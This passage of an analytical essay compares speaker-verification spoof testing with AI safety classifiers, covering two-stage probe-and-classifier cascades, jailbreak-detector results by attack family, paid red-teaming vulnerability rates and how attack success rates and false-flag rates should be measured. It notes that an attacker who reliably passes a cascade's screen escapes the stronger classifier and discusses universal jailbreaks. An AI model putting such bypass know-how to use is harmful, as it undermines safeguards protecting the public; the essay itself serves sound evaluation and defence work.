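A caller with L = 0.2 and G = 0.8 contributes 0.50 and 0.66. Each is below 1, but their sum is 1.16, so the system should reject this caller, who is somewhat doubtful on both counts. Kurnaz and colleagues trained the scoring parts of both detectors together to minimise the a-DCF and reached a minimum of 0.196 on ASVspoof 5. The ensemble that won the challenge had reached 0.076.

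### The two-stage safety cascade

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation needed for their exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with its prompt, with a cascade. A small classifier screens every exchange and escalates about 10% of traffic to a classifier roughly three times its size. Many false positives are acceptable in the first stage because escalation doesn't interrupt the user. The developers set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

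The production version replaces the small classifier with a much cheaper linear probe, which escalates about 5.5% of traffic.

| System | Traffic escalated | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | No screen | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | No screen | 150 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | About 10% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | About 5.5% | 3.5 |

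The first cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but screening accounted for only part of the saving. A newer, more efficient second-stage classifier would have cut compute threefold by itself, so the screen contributed a factor of about two. The small classifier that did the screening had to process everything and accounted for 77% of the cascade's compute. Replacing it with the probe removed most of that, so the production version uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier.

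The production version's cost is also more sensitive to changes in traffic. Almost all of that cost comes from the second stage, so doubling the share of traffic escalated would nearly double the total. In the first cascade, the same change would raise the total by less than a quarter.

Voice systems and safety cascades combine their detectors in opposite ways:

| | Voice system | Simple safety cascade |
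|---|---|---|
| Rule | Accept only if both detectors accept | Block only if both classifiers flag |
| A legitimate user is blocked | If either detector rejects them | Only if both classifiers flag them |
| An attack succeeds | Only if it fools both detectors | If it fools either classifier |

Adding a second detector makes a voice system stricter, but placing a screen before a safety classifier makes the system more lenient. The screen saves money and may remove some false flags, but it can't catch anything the stronger classifier would have missed. If an attacker can reliably get past the screen, the stronger classifier never checks their inputs.

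The production cascade doesn't follow the simple rule exactly. For escalated exchanges, it adds 55% of the probe's score to 45% of the classifier's and compares the total with a threshold. A very high probe score can therefore outweigh a low classifier score. Kramár and colleagues use another design for Gemini, in which the probe has two thresholds and a language model classifies only the cases that score between them. Moving the thresholds apart sends more cases to the language model and raises the cost. Multiplying the error rates of the parts would give the wrong overall error rate for either design, even if the errors were independent.

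### A worked example

Suppose a cascade blocks only if both stages flag. The first stage has a false-flag rate of 10% and a miss rate of 1%. The second, tested alone on all traffic, has a false-flag rate of 0.5% and a miss rate of 5%.

If errors are independent, the cascade wrongly flags 10% × 0.5% = 0.05% of harmless exchanges. It detects 99% × 95% = 94.05% of harmful ones, so it misses 5.95%.

If the errors coincide as much as possible, every harmless exchange that the second stage would flag is among the 10% that the first stage escalates. The first stage then removes no false flags, and the cascade's false-flag rate is 0.5%, ten times higher. The miss rate hardly changes. It is 5% if the second stage also misses everything that the first stage misses, and 6% if the two stages never miss the same exchange.

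| | Errors independent | Errors coincide |
|---|---|---|
| False-flag rate | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Miss rate | 5.95% | 5% |
| False flags per million harmless exchanges | 500 | 5,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct, at a prevalence of 0.1% | 65% | 16% |

Developers should expect results close to the second column. The reasons for assuming independence in voice systems mostly don't apply to chained safety classifiers, because both stages screen the same exchange for the same kind of harm, often after training on the same data. For example, both are likely to flag a student's harmless question about toxins.

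Cunningham and colleagues' figures also suggest that the screen tends to escalate the exchanges the second stage would flag. The exchange classifier flagged 0.038% of production traffic, and the first cascade flagged 0.036%. If the screen had escalated a tenth of traffic regardless of what the second stage would flag, the cascade's rate should have been about a tenth of the exchange classifier's. This evidence is indirect because the cascade's second stage was a newer model. However, the developers had set both models' thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat. Some of the flags were presumably correct, and a good screen should escalate those.

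Different kinds of classifier may share fewer errors. On about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than the scores of two separate classifiers correlated with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with the classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of the two separate classifiers. The researchers chose the weights using the test data, which slightly inflates the results for every combination, but equal weights worked almost as well for the combination with the probe. Because the correlations were measured on attacks, they are evidence about misses but don't show how often the two stages wrongly flag the same harmless user.

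*Agentic Security* (2026), which analyses chains of detectors in automated security testing, describes the extreme case, where the second stage always repeats the first stage's mistakes and so adds no evidence. The paper warns that two prompts to the same model are "one detector with extra latency".

### What to measure end to end

The exact formula for the false-flag rate of a simple cascade needs no assumption about independence:

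cascade's false-flag rate = first stage's false-flag rate × second stage's false-flag rate on the harmless exchanges that the first stage flagged

In the example, the last factor is 0.5% if errors are independent and 5% if they coincide. A developer who tests the second stage only on unfiltered traffic can't know which is right. To find out, the developer must test it on exchanges that the screen escalates at its production threshold.

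Testing the whole cascade takes little more compute than normal operation. To measure a false-flag rate of 0.05% to within 30%, the developer runs about 60,000 independent harmless conversations through the cascade, but only about 6,000 reach the second stage. Running the second stage once on every conversation is also worthwhile, because it shows which harmful exchanges the first stage missed in each attack family.

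The second stage also needs a threshold suited to escalated traffic. If 0.1% of all exchanges are harmful, about 1% of those escalated by the first stage in the example are harmful. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false flag, the threshold β therefore falls from 99.9 to about 10. The second stage's likelihood ratios must then be calibrated on escalated exchanges too, because ratios calibrated on all traffic would double-count the evidence that both stages share.

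The a-DCF uses separate error rates for two kinds of impostor because they fail in different ways, and a safety test can do the same for harmless users. With thresholds set for the same flag rate on WildChat, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. An end-to-end test should therefore report at least three rates: misses, false flags on ordinary conversations, and false flags on harmless conversations about dangerous subjects. The developer can then combine them into one score, as the a-DCF does.

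## How should attackers be counted?

In NIST's tests, the speakers who don't match the target are other people talking in their own voices, whom the ASVspoof organisers call zero-effort impostors. Replacing them with another large group would leave the error rate about the same. But deliberate attackers keep trying until something works and then reuse it, so a miss rate for attacks depends on which attacks the tester chose and how hard the attackers tried.

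ISO/IEC 30107-3 (ISO, 2023), an international standard for testing detectors of attacks on biometric sensors, explains that a tester can recruit a representative group of users but can't draw a representative sample of attacks, because nobody has a list of all the possible ones. Small variations produce tens of thousands of kinds of fake fingerprints. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of trials, and the results still wouldn't apply to a new material. A more experienced tester may also succeed more often with the same kind of fake, so two laboratories can run similar tests and get different error rates.

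### Keeping attack families apart

The early ASVspoof challenges let teams train on some of the attacks in the evaluation data. According to *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019), the 2015 challenge had ten attacks, five of them in the training data and all ten in the evaluation data. In 2019 the evaluation data had 13 attacks of its own, but the training and development data had the same six, so teams couldn't use the development data to check how their detectors handled unfamiliar attacks.

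The fifth challenge used different attacks and different speakers in each part of the data. *ASVspoof 5* describes how the organisers and two groups of volunteers built it:

1. The organisers divided a public speech collection into three separate parts.
2. The first group of volunteers used the first part to build eight attacks, which went into the training data. The organisers also used these attacks to train stand-in detectors.
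3. The second group built new attacks with the second part, tested them on the stand-in detectors and tuned them.
4. The tuned attacks then imitated speakers from the third part. Eight of these attacks went into the development data and 16 into the evaluation data.

The stand-in countermeasures included AASIST and RawNet2, two designs the organisers also used as baselines. The volunteers had therefore tuned their attacks against these designs, but not against the teams' own detectors. An attacker who could tune fakes against a particular team's detector would probably fool it more often than the challenge's attacks did.

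"Unseen" attacks can also be closely related to seen ones. At least half of the 16 evaluation attacks reuse or extend a method from the development data. *SpoofCeleb* (2024), another collection of fake speech, identifies such relationships. Of its nine evaluation attacks, two use familiar designs in new configurations, and five share no component with any training attack. Reporting results separately for these groups shows how well a detector generalizes beyond the attacks it was trained on.

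Which attacks are in the training data can matter more than how many there are. In *Not All Attacks Are Learned Equally in Speech Deepfake Detection*, Singh, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) trained three detectors on the 2019 data, whose six training attacks include four text-to-speech systems. One version of the training data used half of the recordings from each of the four systems. Six others each used all the recordings from two systems and none from the other two, which kept the amount of data the same. The best detector had an EER of 0.70% when trained on recordings from all four systems. Leaving out systems A1 and A4 raised its EER to 17.81%, but leaving out any other pair never raised it above 1.6%. That detector apparently needed either A1 or A4, which a count of its training attacks would not have shown.

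### The worst family or the average?

Under ISO's standard, testers report a separate miss rate for each "species", a group of attacks made by the same method, which safety researchers would call an attack family. The summary measure is the highest miss rate of any species at a given attack potential, which combines the attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation. The standard covers only attacks at the sensor, which excludes fake audio fed directly into a phone line, but its way of reporting errors would work for any detector.

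ISO gives an example with ten species and 100 trials of each. The first system detects every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, for an average of 90%. The second detects 85% of each species. ISO considers the first system less secure because anyone who learns about the tenth species can defeat it every time. If something else prevented attackers from using that species, the first system would be better.

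The choice between these systems depends on the share of attacks, q, that use the tenth species. The first system detects 1 − q of all attacks, so it beats the second only while q is below 15%. Its average of 90% is correct only if q is 10%, which was the share in the test because the tester ran the same number of trials for each species. Attackers have no reason to keep to that share once they know what works.

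Pooled results for voice detectors hide similar differences. The countermeasure in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* has a pooled EER of 3.60% on ASVspoof 5, but its EER for individual attacks ranges from 0.48% to 7.74%. Its EER varies less across types of audio compression, from 2.88% to 4.48%. The detector in *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* has a pooled EER of only 0.14%, but 146 of the 302 errors in its breakdown come from A28, one of 16 attacks and also the hardest for the first countermeasure.

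Tehabsim and colleagues' results for MTK, the jailbreak detector that compares activations, show how much the choice of summary matters. The table uses the threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts.

| Chat model protected by MTK | Average detection over 12 families | Detection of the worst family |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 74.2% | 0.2% |
| Mistral | 60.8% | 10.8% |
| Llama-2 | 57.0% | 3.4% |
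| Vicuna | 55.4% | 2.6% |

MTK has both its best average and its worst minimum on Llama-3. An attacker who knew the results for each family would find none of the four models well protected, since the best minimum is 10.8%.

The worst-family rate is a maximum, so chance pushes it up when each family has few test cases. If a classifier misses 10% of every family and the tester has 100 cases from each of 16 families, the worst measured miss rate will average about 16%. ASVspoof 5 largely avoids this problem because its evaluation data contain about 34,000 recordings per attack, according to *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026), a study of gender bias in fake-speech detectors. Adding a family to a test can also raise the worst rate but never lower it, so a developer may look worse for testing more thoroughly. Worst-family rates are comparable only when both classifiers were tested on the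 same families, with enough cases in each.

### Teaching a detector one family

A developer who finds a badly covered family will naturally add examples of it. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this by adding prompts resembling the SAA jailbreaks to MTK's reference set, none of which appeared in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 malicious examples with ordinary harmful prompts. They averaged the results over three reference sets. Each cell gives the detection rate for SAA, then the average for the other 11 families.

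| Replacement | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% / 61% | 0.2% / 79% | 44% / 47% | 1% / 56% |
| Ordinary harmful prompts | 0% / 56% | 0.2% / 79% | 36% / 42% | 1% / 56% |
| Prompts resembling SAA | 71% / 56% | 100% / 73% | 32% / 10% | 100% / 49% |

On Llama-3, the control shows that the SAA-like prompts caused both the jump in SAA detection and the drop of about six percentage points in detection of the other families. On Llama-2, detection of the other families was no lower than in the control. On Mistral, the control lowered it only slightly, so the SAA-like prompts caused most of the collapse.

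Even random changes to the reference set can change the measured detection rate. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew the set at random and kept the test prompts fixed, detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. Because a result from one draw may be luck, they recommend testing several draws.

Once a developer has used examples of an attack family in development, the detection rate for that family is no longer a good measure of how well the classifier detects unfamiliar attacks. If the developer keeps adding the attacks the classifier missed and repeating the same test, the results will improve even if detection of new attacks is getting worse. To prevent this, the developer can keep some families out of development altogether, as the ASVspoof organisers did, and retest all the other families after each addition.

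### Thirteen weaknesses against one

Fixed attack sets can't measure how people respond to a new defence. Anthropic therefore paid outsiders to attack its classifiers in a series of tests reported by Cunningham and colleagues. Attackers received eight forbidden questions and looked for a single method of getting detailed answers to all of them. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

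The table gives vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts, with 95% intervals calculated from the Poisson distribution, which describes how much a count varies by chance when events occur independently at a constant average rate.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 100,000 | 95% interval | Methods that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 1.00–3.20 | 4 |
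| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.11–3.20 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.29–2.05 | 0 |
| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.01–2.81 | 0 |

The upper limit for the final system is 2.81 vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts. At that rate, attackers would find 5.57 on average in 198,000 attempts, and the chance of their finding one or none would be e^(−5.57) × (1 + 5.57), or 2.5%. Any higher rate would make the actual result even less likely.

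All four intervals overlap, and the rate measured for the oldest system, 1.87, lies inside each of the other three. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two rates are equal, so a direct comparison is better. If the oldest and final systems had the same true rate, the final system would have one or none of their combined 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. Likewise, if the exchange classifier had the same true rate as the oldest system, it would have two or fewer of their combined 15 about 25% of the time. The later systems may well be safer, but these counts are too small to show it. If the measured rates of the oldest and final systems were exactly right, Anthropic would need more than a million attempts on each for an 80% chance of confirming the difference.

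The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the attempts weren't independent. An attacker who finds a promising approach makes many similar attempts, and one skilled person can find several vulnerabilities. Anthropic also changed the rules before testing the cascade and the final system. It raised the maximum payment from $25,000 to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave attackers practice questions with the grading criteria. These changes should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, which biases the comparison against the later systems. But Anthropic also paid less for methods that answered only some of the questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting methods that answered six or seven.

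### What 1,736 hours can show

In an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts, nobody found a method for getting answers to all eight questions from the final system. This is good evidence that such a method is hard to find for people like the participants, working for a reward of up to $35,000. The final system also did better than the oldest one, on which attackers found four such methods after a self-reported average of 27 hours each.

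Such a method could still exist despite this result. If discoveries occur at a constant rate, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about one discovery per 580 hours. At that upper limit, 100 people who each spent 40 hours searching would find about seven methods. A service with millions of users could easily attract 100 determined attackers, and if any of them published a method, everyone could use it.

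In the test of the two-stage cascade, the paid attackers found no method that got answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. A similar programme found no such method against the final system, but this is only weak evidence that those experts would also fail. Attackers may also have more time, better tools or a reason to keep their discoveries secret.

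### Why an attack success rate isn't a fixed probability

Suppose a classifier misses 10% of harmful requests. If attempts are independent and each has a 10% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

That calculation also assumes that every request has the same chance. The same average can arise in other ways, with very different results for a persistent attacker:

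| Chance of getting through on each attempt | Average miss rate | Requests that succeed within 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for every request | 10% | 88% |
| 20% for half of the requests, 0% for the rest | 10% | 49% |
| 100% for a tenth of the requests, 0% for the rest | 10% | 10% |

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found this effect when they asked an open chat model 100 harmful questions many times under various settings. Under most settings, about 20% of single answers were harmful. The share of questions with at least one harmful answer in 49 tries varied much more from setting to setting, because the settings changed how the risk was spread among the questions.

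Published success rates often mix the two kinds of measurement. Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an established one on only 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new method had 392 answers per request to choose from, while the established one had only one. A method with a 1% chance per answer would succeed 98% of the time in 392 independent tries. In another test, they gave a model 160 unaltered prompts 50 times each, and for 83% of the prompts at least one answer counted as a success. A complicated jailbreak that succeeds 80% of the time in 50 tries may therefore be no better than repeating the unaltered prompt.

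The judge that decides what counts as harmful can distort a comparison too. If it recognises a share T of the truly successful attacks and wrongly counts a share F of the failures as successes, then:

measured success rate = T × true rate + F × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. If the judge more often misses successes on one system and more often counts failures as successes on the other, the measured rates could be 46% and 60%. Equal accuracy doesn't prevent this, so evaluators need to measure how often the judge makes each kind of error on each system.

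The true success rate also changes when attackers share methods. Suppose 1,000 people each make one attempt, and 10% of them succeed. One of the 100 who succeeded then publishes a method that works 90% of the time. If the other 999 use it, about 900 of them succeed, and the classifier's miss rate rises from 10% to 90% even though the classifier hasn't changed.

### Measuring effort

Because persistence and sharing matter so much, it is more informative to ask how much work an attack takes than how often it succeeds. Each measure of effort has a weakness:

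- **Vulnerabilities per attempt** allow for differences in the amount of testing, but an automated attempt counts as much as one that took an expert an hour to prepare.
- **Time to discovery** is closer to the attacker's real cost, but averages usually leave out people who found nothing. If ten people each plan to spend 100 hours and one succeeds after 30, the average discovery time is 30 hours, although the group spent 930 hours for one success.
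- **Earliest discovery** shows how soon trouble might start, but it falls as the number of discoveries grows.

The last problem affects Cunningham and colleagues' results. They note that attackers took 30 hours to find the first vulnerability in the final system, longer than in any of the other three. But attackers found only one vulnerability in it, so 30 hours is also the average. If discovery times followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 hours, the earliest of 13 discoveries would come after about 2.3 hours on average. The oldest system would then look much weaker on this measure even if each discovery were just as hard. Cunningham and colleagues recognise that such measures depend on the volume of testing, and they rely mainly on the rate per attempt.

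ISO's attack potential covers more than the attacker's time. The standard doesn't define levels of difficulty, but VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3*, a company's guide to the standard, explains that the testing laboratory iBeta sets its own levels, based on the time, skill, equipment and money needed to prepare an attack. A safety developer could do the same and report the worst family at each level. Missing an attack that takes a beginner ten minutes is a more urgent problem than missing one that takes a specialist team a month, but a difficult attack becomes easy once somebody shares it. If 1,000 people use a method that took 30 hours to develop, the development time is less than two minutes per person. Developers should therefore record the resources needed to discover a method separately from those needed to repeat it.

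For discovery, the most useful result would be the share of all testers, including those who gave up, who had succeeded after 1, 10 and 100 hours. Survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times, can estimate this even when people stop at different points. The developer would need to log hours for every tester, not just those who claim a reward.

### The case for fixed attack sets

Fixed sets remain useful because they give every classifier the same attacks. On ASVspoof 5, the attacks can't explain why two teams score differently, but two Anthropic systems might score differently because the attackers, questions or payments differed. A developer can also easily rerun a fixed set after every update and include enough cases to estimate the miss rate for each attack family.

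A fixed set of attacks is a limited test because the attacks don't adapt to the detector. Tehabsim and colleagues tested only published jailbreaks from attackers who knew nothing about the detectors, and they state that attackers who optimise against a detector are a stronger threat. A high miss rate on a fixed set is strong evidence that a detector is weak, since even attackers who don't adapt get through, but a low miss rate is much weaker evidence that it is safe.

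Developers can combine the methods by turning the results of each human test into a new fixed set. Cunningham and colleagues did this with about 7,000 exchanges, using only those from attackers whose work had never gone into training the classifiers. Separating the data by attacker, much as ASVspoof 5 separates its data by speaker and attack family, keeps one person's habits from appearing in both training and testing. The set becomes outdated as attackers learn, so developers have to keep paying people to find attacks it doesn't include.

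## How many incidents does an error rate imply?

Miss rates and false-flag rates each describe one class of traffic, so neither is enough to work out how many mistakes a service will make in a day. Corne van Biljon of Gendac, a buyer of speaker verification software, raised the same complaint. He wanted to know how many errors a typical verifier would make in a hundred trials, and Brümmer and colleagues thank him for insisting on a direct answer. The number depends on how common the target speaker is, but it has an upper limit.

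### The limit on total error

The share of all trials that a detector gets wrong is:

total error = prior × miss rate + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate

If the likelihood ratios are accurate and both errors are equally bad, the Bayes threshold gives the lowest total error of any threshold. It therefore does at least as well as each of these policies:

- Rejecting every trial gets only the target trials wrong, so the total error is the prior.
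- Accepting every trial gets all the others wrong, so the total error is 1 − prior.
- At the EER threshold, both error rates equal the EER, so the total error is the EER whatever the prior.

It follows that:

total error ≤ min(prior, 1 − prior, EER)

A well-calibrated verifier with an EER of 2% makes at most two errors per hundred trials on average, and at most one if the target is present in only 1% of trials. Brümmer and colleagues use calculus to show that the lowest possible total error varies with the prior but never exceeds the EER. It equals the EER at the least favourable prior, which gives the EER a practical meaning it otherwise lacks.

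The limit fails if the ratios are badly calibrated or the user supplies the wrong prior. In the extreme case, if a user enters a prior of 1 when every trial comes from a different speaker, the verifier gets every trial wrong. The limit also applies only to thresholds chosen to minimize errors, so it doesn't cover most safety classifiers.

Even where the limit holds, it is little help when harm is rare. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, the limit is one error in 100,000 for any classifier with an EER above 0.001%, and a classifier that never flags anything meets it. Brümmer and colleagues also give a version for unequal costs. Its first two terms are the cost of a miss times the prior and the cost of a false alarm times (1 − prior). In place of the EER, it uses the expected cost at the threshold where the two error rates, each multiplied by its cost, are equal.

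### Ten million conversations a day

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and 100 of them are harmful, or one in 100,000. Its classifier misses 10% of harmful conversations. The table compares two false-flag rates. Its last row assumes that each reviewer spends five minutes on each flag and works eight hours a day.

| | False-flag rate of 0.05% | False-flag rate of 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
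| Harmful conversations missed | 10 | 10 |
| Harmful conversations caught | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5,000 | 38,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1.8% | 0.24% |
| Reviewers needed | 53 | 397 |

At the lower rate, the classifier makes 5,010 errors a day, about 50 times as many as it would make if it flagged nothing. It is worth running only if the 90 misses it prevents would do more harm than the 5,000 false flags it causes, so a miss must be more than about 56 times as bad as a false flag. At the higher rate, a miss must be more than about 422 times as bad. Most people would accept either ratio for help with weapons of mass destruction. The false-flag rate would have to fall to 0.0009% for half of the flags to be correct.

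The ratio of 56 is an average over all the flags, and the conversations with the lowest flagged scores are much less likely to be harmful than that average suggests. If the scores of harmful and harmless conversations follow bell curves of equal spread, a score at the threshold is about 99 times as probable for a harmful conversation as for a harmless one. The odds that such a conversation is harmful are still only about 1 to 1,000, so flagging it makes sense only if a miss is at least as bad as about 1,000 false flags. A developer who considers a miss as bad as 200 false flags would be right to run this classifier but should raise its threshold.

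The harm a false flag does depends on how the service responds to it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a monitor at Anthropic with a false-flag rate of 1%. After each response, the system asks Claude to assess the conversation and report the kind of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation. In the example, that rate would produce 100,000 false flags a day. That would be intolerable if each one blocked a user, but reviewers can start with the highest priorities and leave the rest.

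A false flag does more harm when it blocks a request. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still blocking dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. When harm is rare, a cut that large must remove mostly false flags. In the example, it would remove about 4,330 of the 5,090 flags, and 98% of those would be false even if every correct flag were removed too. The size of the cut therefore doesn't show whether detection got worse.

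### What the production figures count

The rates in the table come from Anthropic's published results, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is for the classifiers that Sharma and colleagues described in 2025. According to Anthropic's announcement of that system, it is an increase in refusals, measured on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, and was not statistically significant. It amounts to 19 extra refusals. A symmetrical 95% interval around 0.38% that includes zero must also reach at least 0.76%, so the true increase could have been zero or twice the published figure.

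Cunningham and colleagues measured the successor's 0.05% flag rate on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025. They used a shadow deployment, in which classifiers score real traffic without affecting users. The rate includes correct flags as well as false ones, and it is a share of queries, not conversations.

Anthropic describes the change as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison suggests a smaller improvement. Their version of the older design, with separate input and output classifiers, refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the final system's 0.05% is a drop of about a third. The two intermediate systems refused even less. The developers had set the older system's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, which may explain why its rate is so far below 0.38%. The successor is probably less of a nuisance to users than the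 2025 system, but these figures don't show by how much.

Confusing the flag rate with the false-flag rate makes little difference here. In the example, the 90 correct flags raise the flag rate from 0.05% to 0.0509%, which a user would never notice. But anyone who wants to measure harmful traffic has to estimate it from that extra 0.0009 percentage points.

### From one exchange to a whole conversation

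A conversation has many exchanges, and each is another chance of a false flag. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a conversation of 20 exchanges is:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰ = 1.0%

If errors are independent, a classifier with an error rate of 0.05% per exchange has a 9.5% chance of making at least one error in a coding session of 200 exchanges. At a rate of 0.38% per exchange, the chance is already 7.3% after 20 exchanges.

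The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. A rate of 0.05% per query adds up to 0.38% per conversation after about eight independent queries. If conversations were typically longer, the successor could interrupt a larger share of them than the 2025 figure implies for the original, even though the successor's rate looks seven times lower.

False flags affect the most conversations when the classifier's errors are independent. At the other extreme, a classifier that wrongly flags one exchange also flags the other 19 in the same conversation, so only 0.05% of conversations are affected. The total number of flags is the same in both cases. In the example, 10 million conversations of 20 exchanges each would produce about 100,000 false flags a day, spread over anywhere from 5,000 to 99,500 conversations.

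Published figures on distress among ChatGPT users suggest that sensitive messages cluster by user. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that by mid-2025, more than 700 million weekly users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day. That is about 25 messages per user per week. If the signs were scattered at random over messages, about 0.25% of users would show them in a week, more than three times OpenAI's estimate. So the affected users must average three or four such messages each per week. The calculation is rough because the two sets of figures come from different months, but the gap is large.

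ChatGPT has since grown to more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report from December 2026 that cites Bloomberg. If each user still sends as many messages as in 2025, the total is about 4.3 billion a day. A classifier with a false-flag rate of 0.05% per message would wrongly flag about 2.1 million messages a day, and one with a rate of 0.38% would wrongly flag about 16 million. OpenAI doesn't use Anthropic's classifiers, so these figures only illustrate what such rates would mean at the size of the largest service.

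### Estimating prevalence from flags

The prevalence in the example is invented, and a real service would have to estimate it. The flag rate is the sum of correct and false flags:

flag rate = prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-flag rate

Here the detection rate is 1 minus the miss rate. Solving for prevalence gives a formula that epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen correction:

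prevalence = (flag rate − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate)

With the exact figures from the example, the formula gives (0.0509% − 0.05%) / (90% − 0.05%), or 0.001%, which is correct. But the developer can only estimate the false-flag rate from a test. The next table shows the formula's results for the same traffic when that estimate is slightly wrong.

| Assumed false-flag rate | Estimated harmful conversations per 100,000 |
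|---|---|
| 0.035% | 17.7 |
| 0.049% | 2.1 |
| 0.050% | 1.0 |
| 0.051% | −0.1 |
| 0.065% | −15.7 |

An error in the false-flag rate of one fiftieth of its value can double the estimated prevalence or make it negative. The first and last rows show the limits of what a test on 60,000 independent harmless conversations can establish, since it measures a rate of 0.05% to within 30%. To estimate prevalence to within 30%, the developer would need a test about 3,000 times larger, or about 190 million conversations. They would also have to be certain that those conversations were harmless, because ordinary traffic contains the one harmful conversation in 100,000 that they are trying to count.

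The detection rate matters much less. If the classifier catches 45% of harmful conversations instead of the assumed 90%, the true prevalence is only twice the estimate.

Reading the flagged conversations gives a far better estimate of prevalence. The developer multiplies the flag rate by the share of flags that reviewers confirm, then divides by the detection rate. Since 1.8% of flags in the example are correct, reviewers who read a random 1,700 of them should find about 30 harmful conversations, enough to estimate the number of correct flags to within about 30%. The reviewers must be accurate, because wrongly confirming just 1% of the false flags would make the estimated prevalence more than 50% too high. Reviewing flags also can't correct for attacks that the classifier never detects, since the detection rate comes from tests on known attacks.

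OpenAI faced the same difficulty with its figures on distress. The company warns that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly, and it compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Its estimate of 0.01% of messages equals that rate, so wrongly counting one ordinary message in 10,000 could account for the whole figure. OpenAI published no error rates with its estimates, so readers can't apply the correction.

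OpenAI's figures also show how easy it is to go wrong when turning a prevalence into a number of incidents. If 0.07% of its 1.2 billion users still show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, that is about 840,000 people. In OpenAI's tests on difficult mental-health conversations, 8% of the new model's answers fell short of the company's guidelines. It would be a mistake to multiply the two and get 67,000 failures a week, because OpenAI picked test conversations that were likely to provoke bad answers, and it states that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The company reports that such failures fell by 65% in production, but it doesn't publish the rate before or after the drop.

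### Which misses lead to harm?

Not every one of the ten daily misses in the example becomes an incident. The model may still refuse or give an answer too vague to use, and some people who get a useful answer will never act on it.

The most serious cases may also be easier to detect. When Zhang and colleagues had Claude assess its own conversations, it flagged 78% of those that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful and 94% of those marked as high-priority. The overall miss rate of 22% therefore overstates the danger of relying on this monitor, at least for harms that the stronger classifier can recognise. Neither figure includes conversations that both missed. Zhang and colleagues also report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified.

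One incident can also involve many conversations. Zhang and colleagues cite an espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in 2025, in which attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly thirty organisations. Someone counting missed exchanges would have recorded many separate errors, although stopping one group early would have prevented them all.

For a project with many steps, it matters most whether the misses are concentrated in one person's requests. Suppose someone needs detailed answers to 20 dangerous questions and the classifier misses 10% of harmful requests. If the misses are independent, the person needs about ten attempts per question, or about 200 requests, of which about 180 would be flagged. A harmless user who made 200 requests would set off 0.1 flags on average. Any service that counted flags by account would notice the difference long before the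 person finished, even though nearly all individual flags are wrong.

If the person has a universal jailbreak, all 20 requests succeed on the first attempt, so there are no flags to count. An average miss rate of 10% is compatible with either case.

Misses can also cluster in time. The service in the example receives 36,500 harmful conversations a year and misses 3,650 of them. It might miss ten a day, or it might catch everything for most of the year and miss everything for the five weeks after somebody publishes a jailbreak. The annual miss rate is the same in both cases, but in the second, a developer who tested outside those five weeks would report a miss rate of zero.

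### Forecasting failures too rare to test

Some failures are so rare that no test of practical size will contain one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict them from prompts that seem safe. A language model's answers vary, so a prompt it refuses once may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each test prompt, which they call the elicitation probability. They then examine how the highest of these probabilities grow with the number of prompts.

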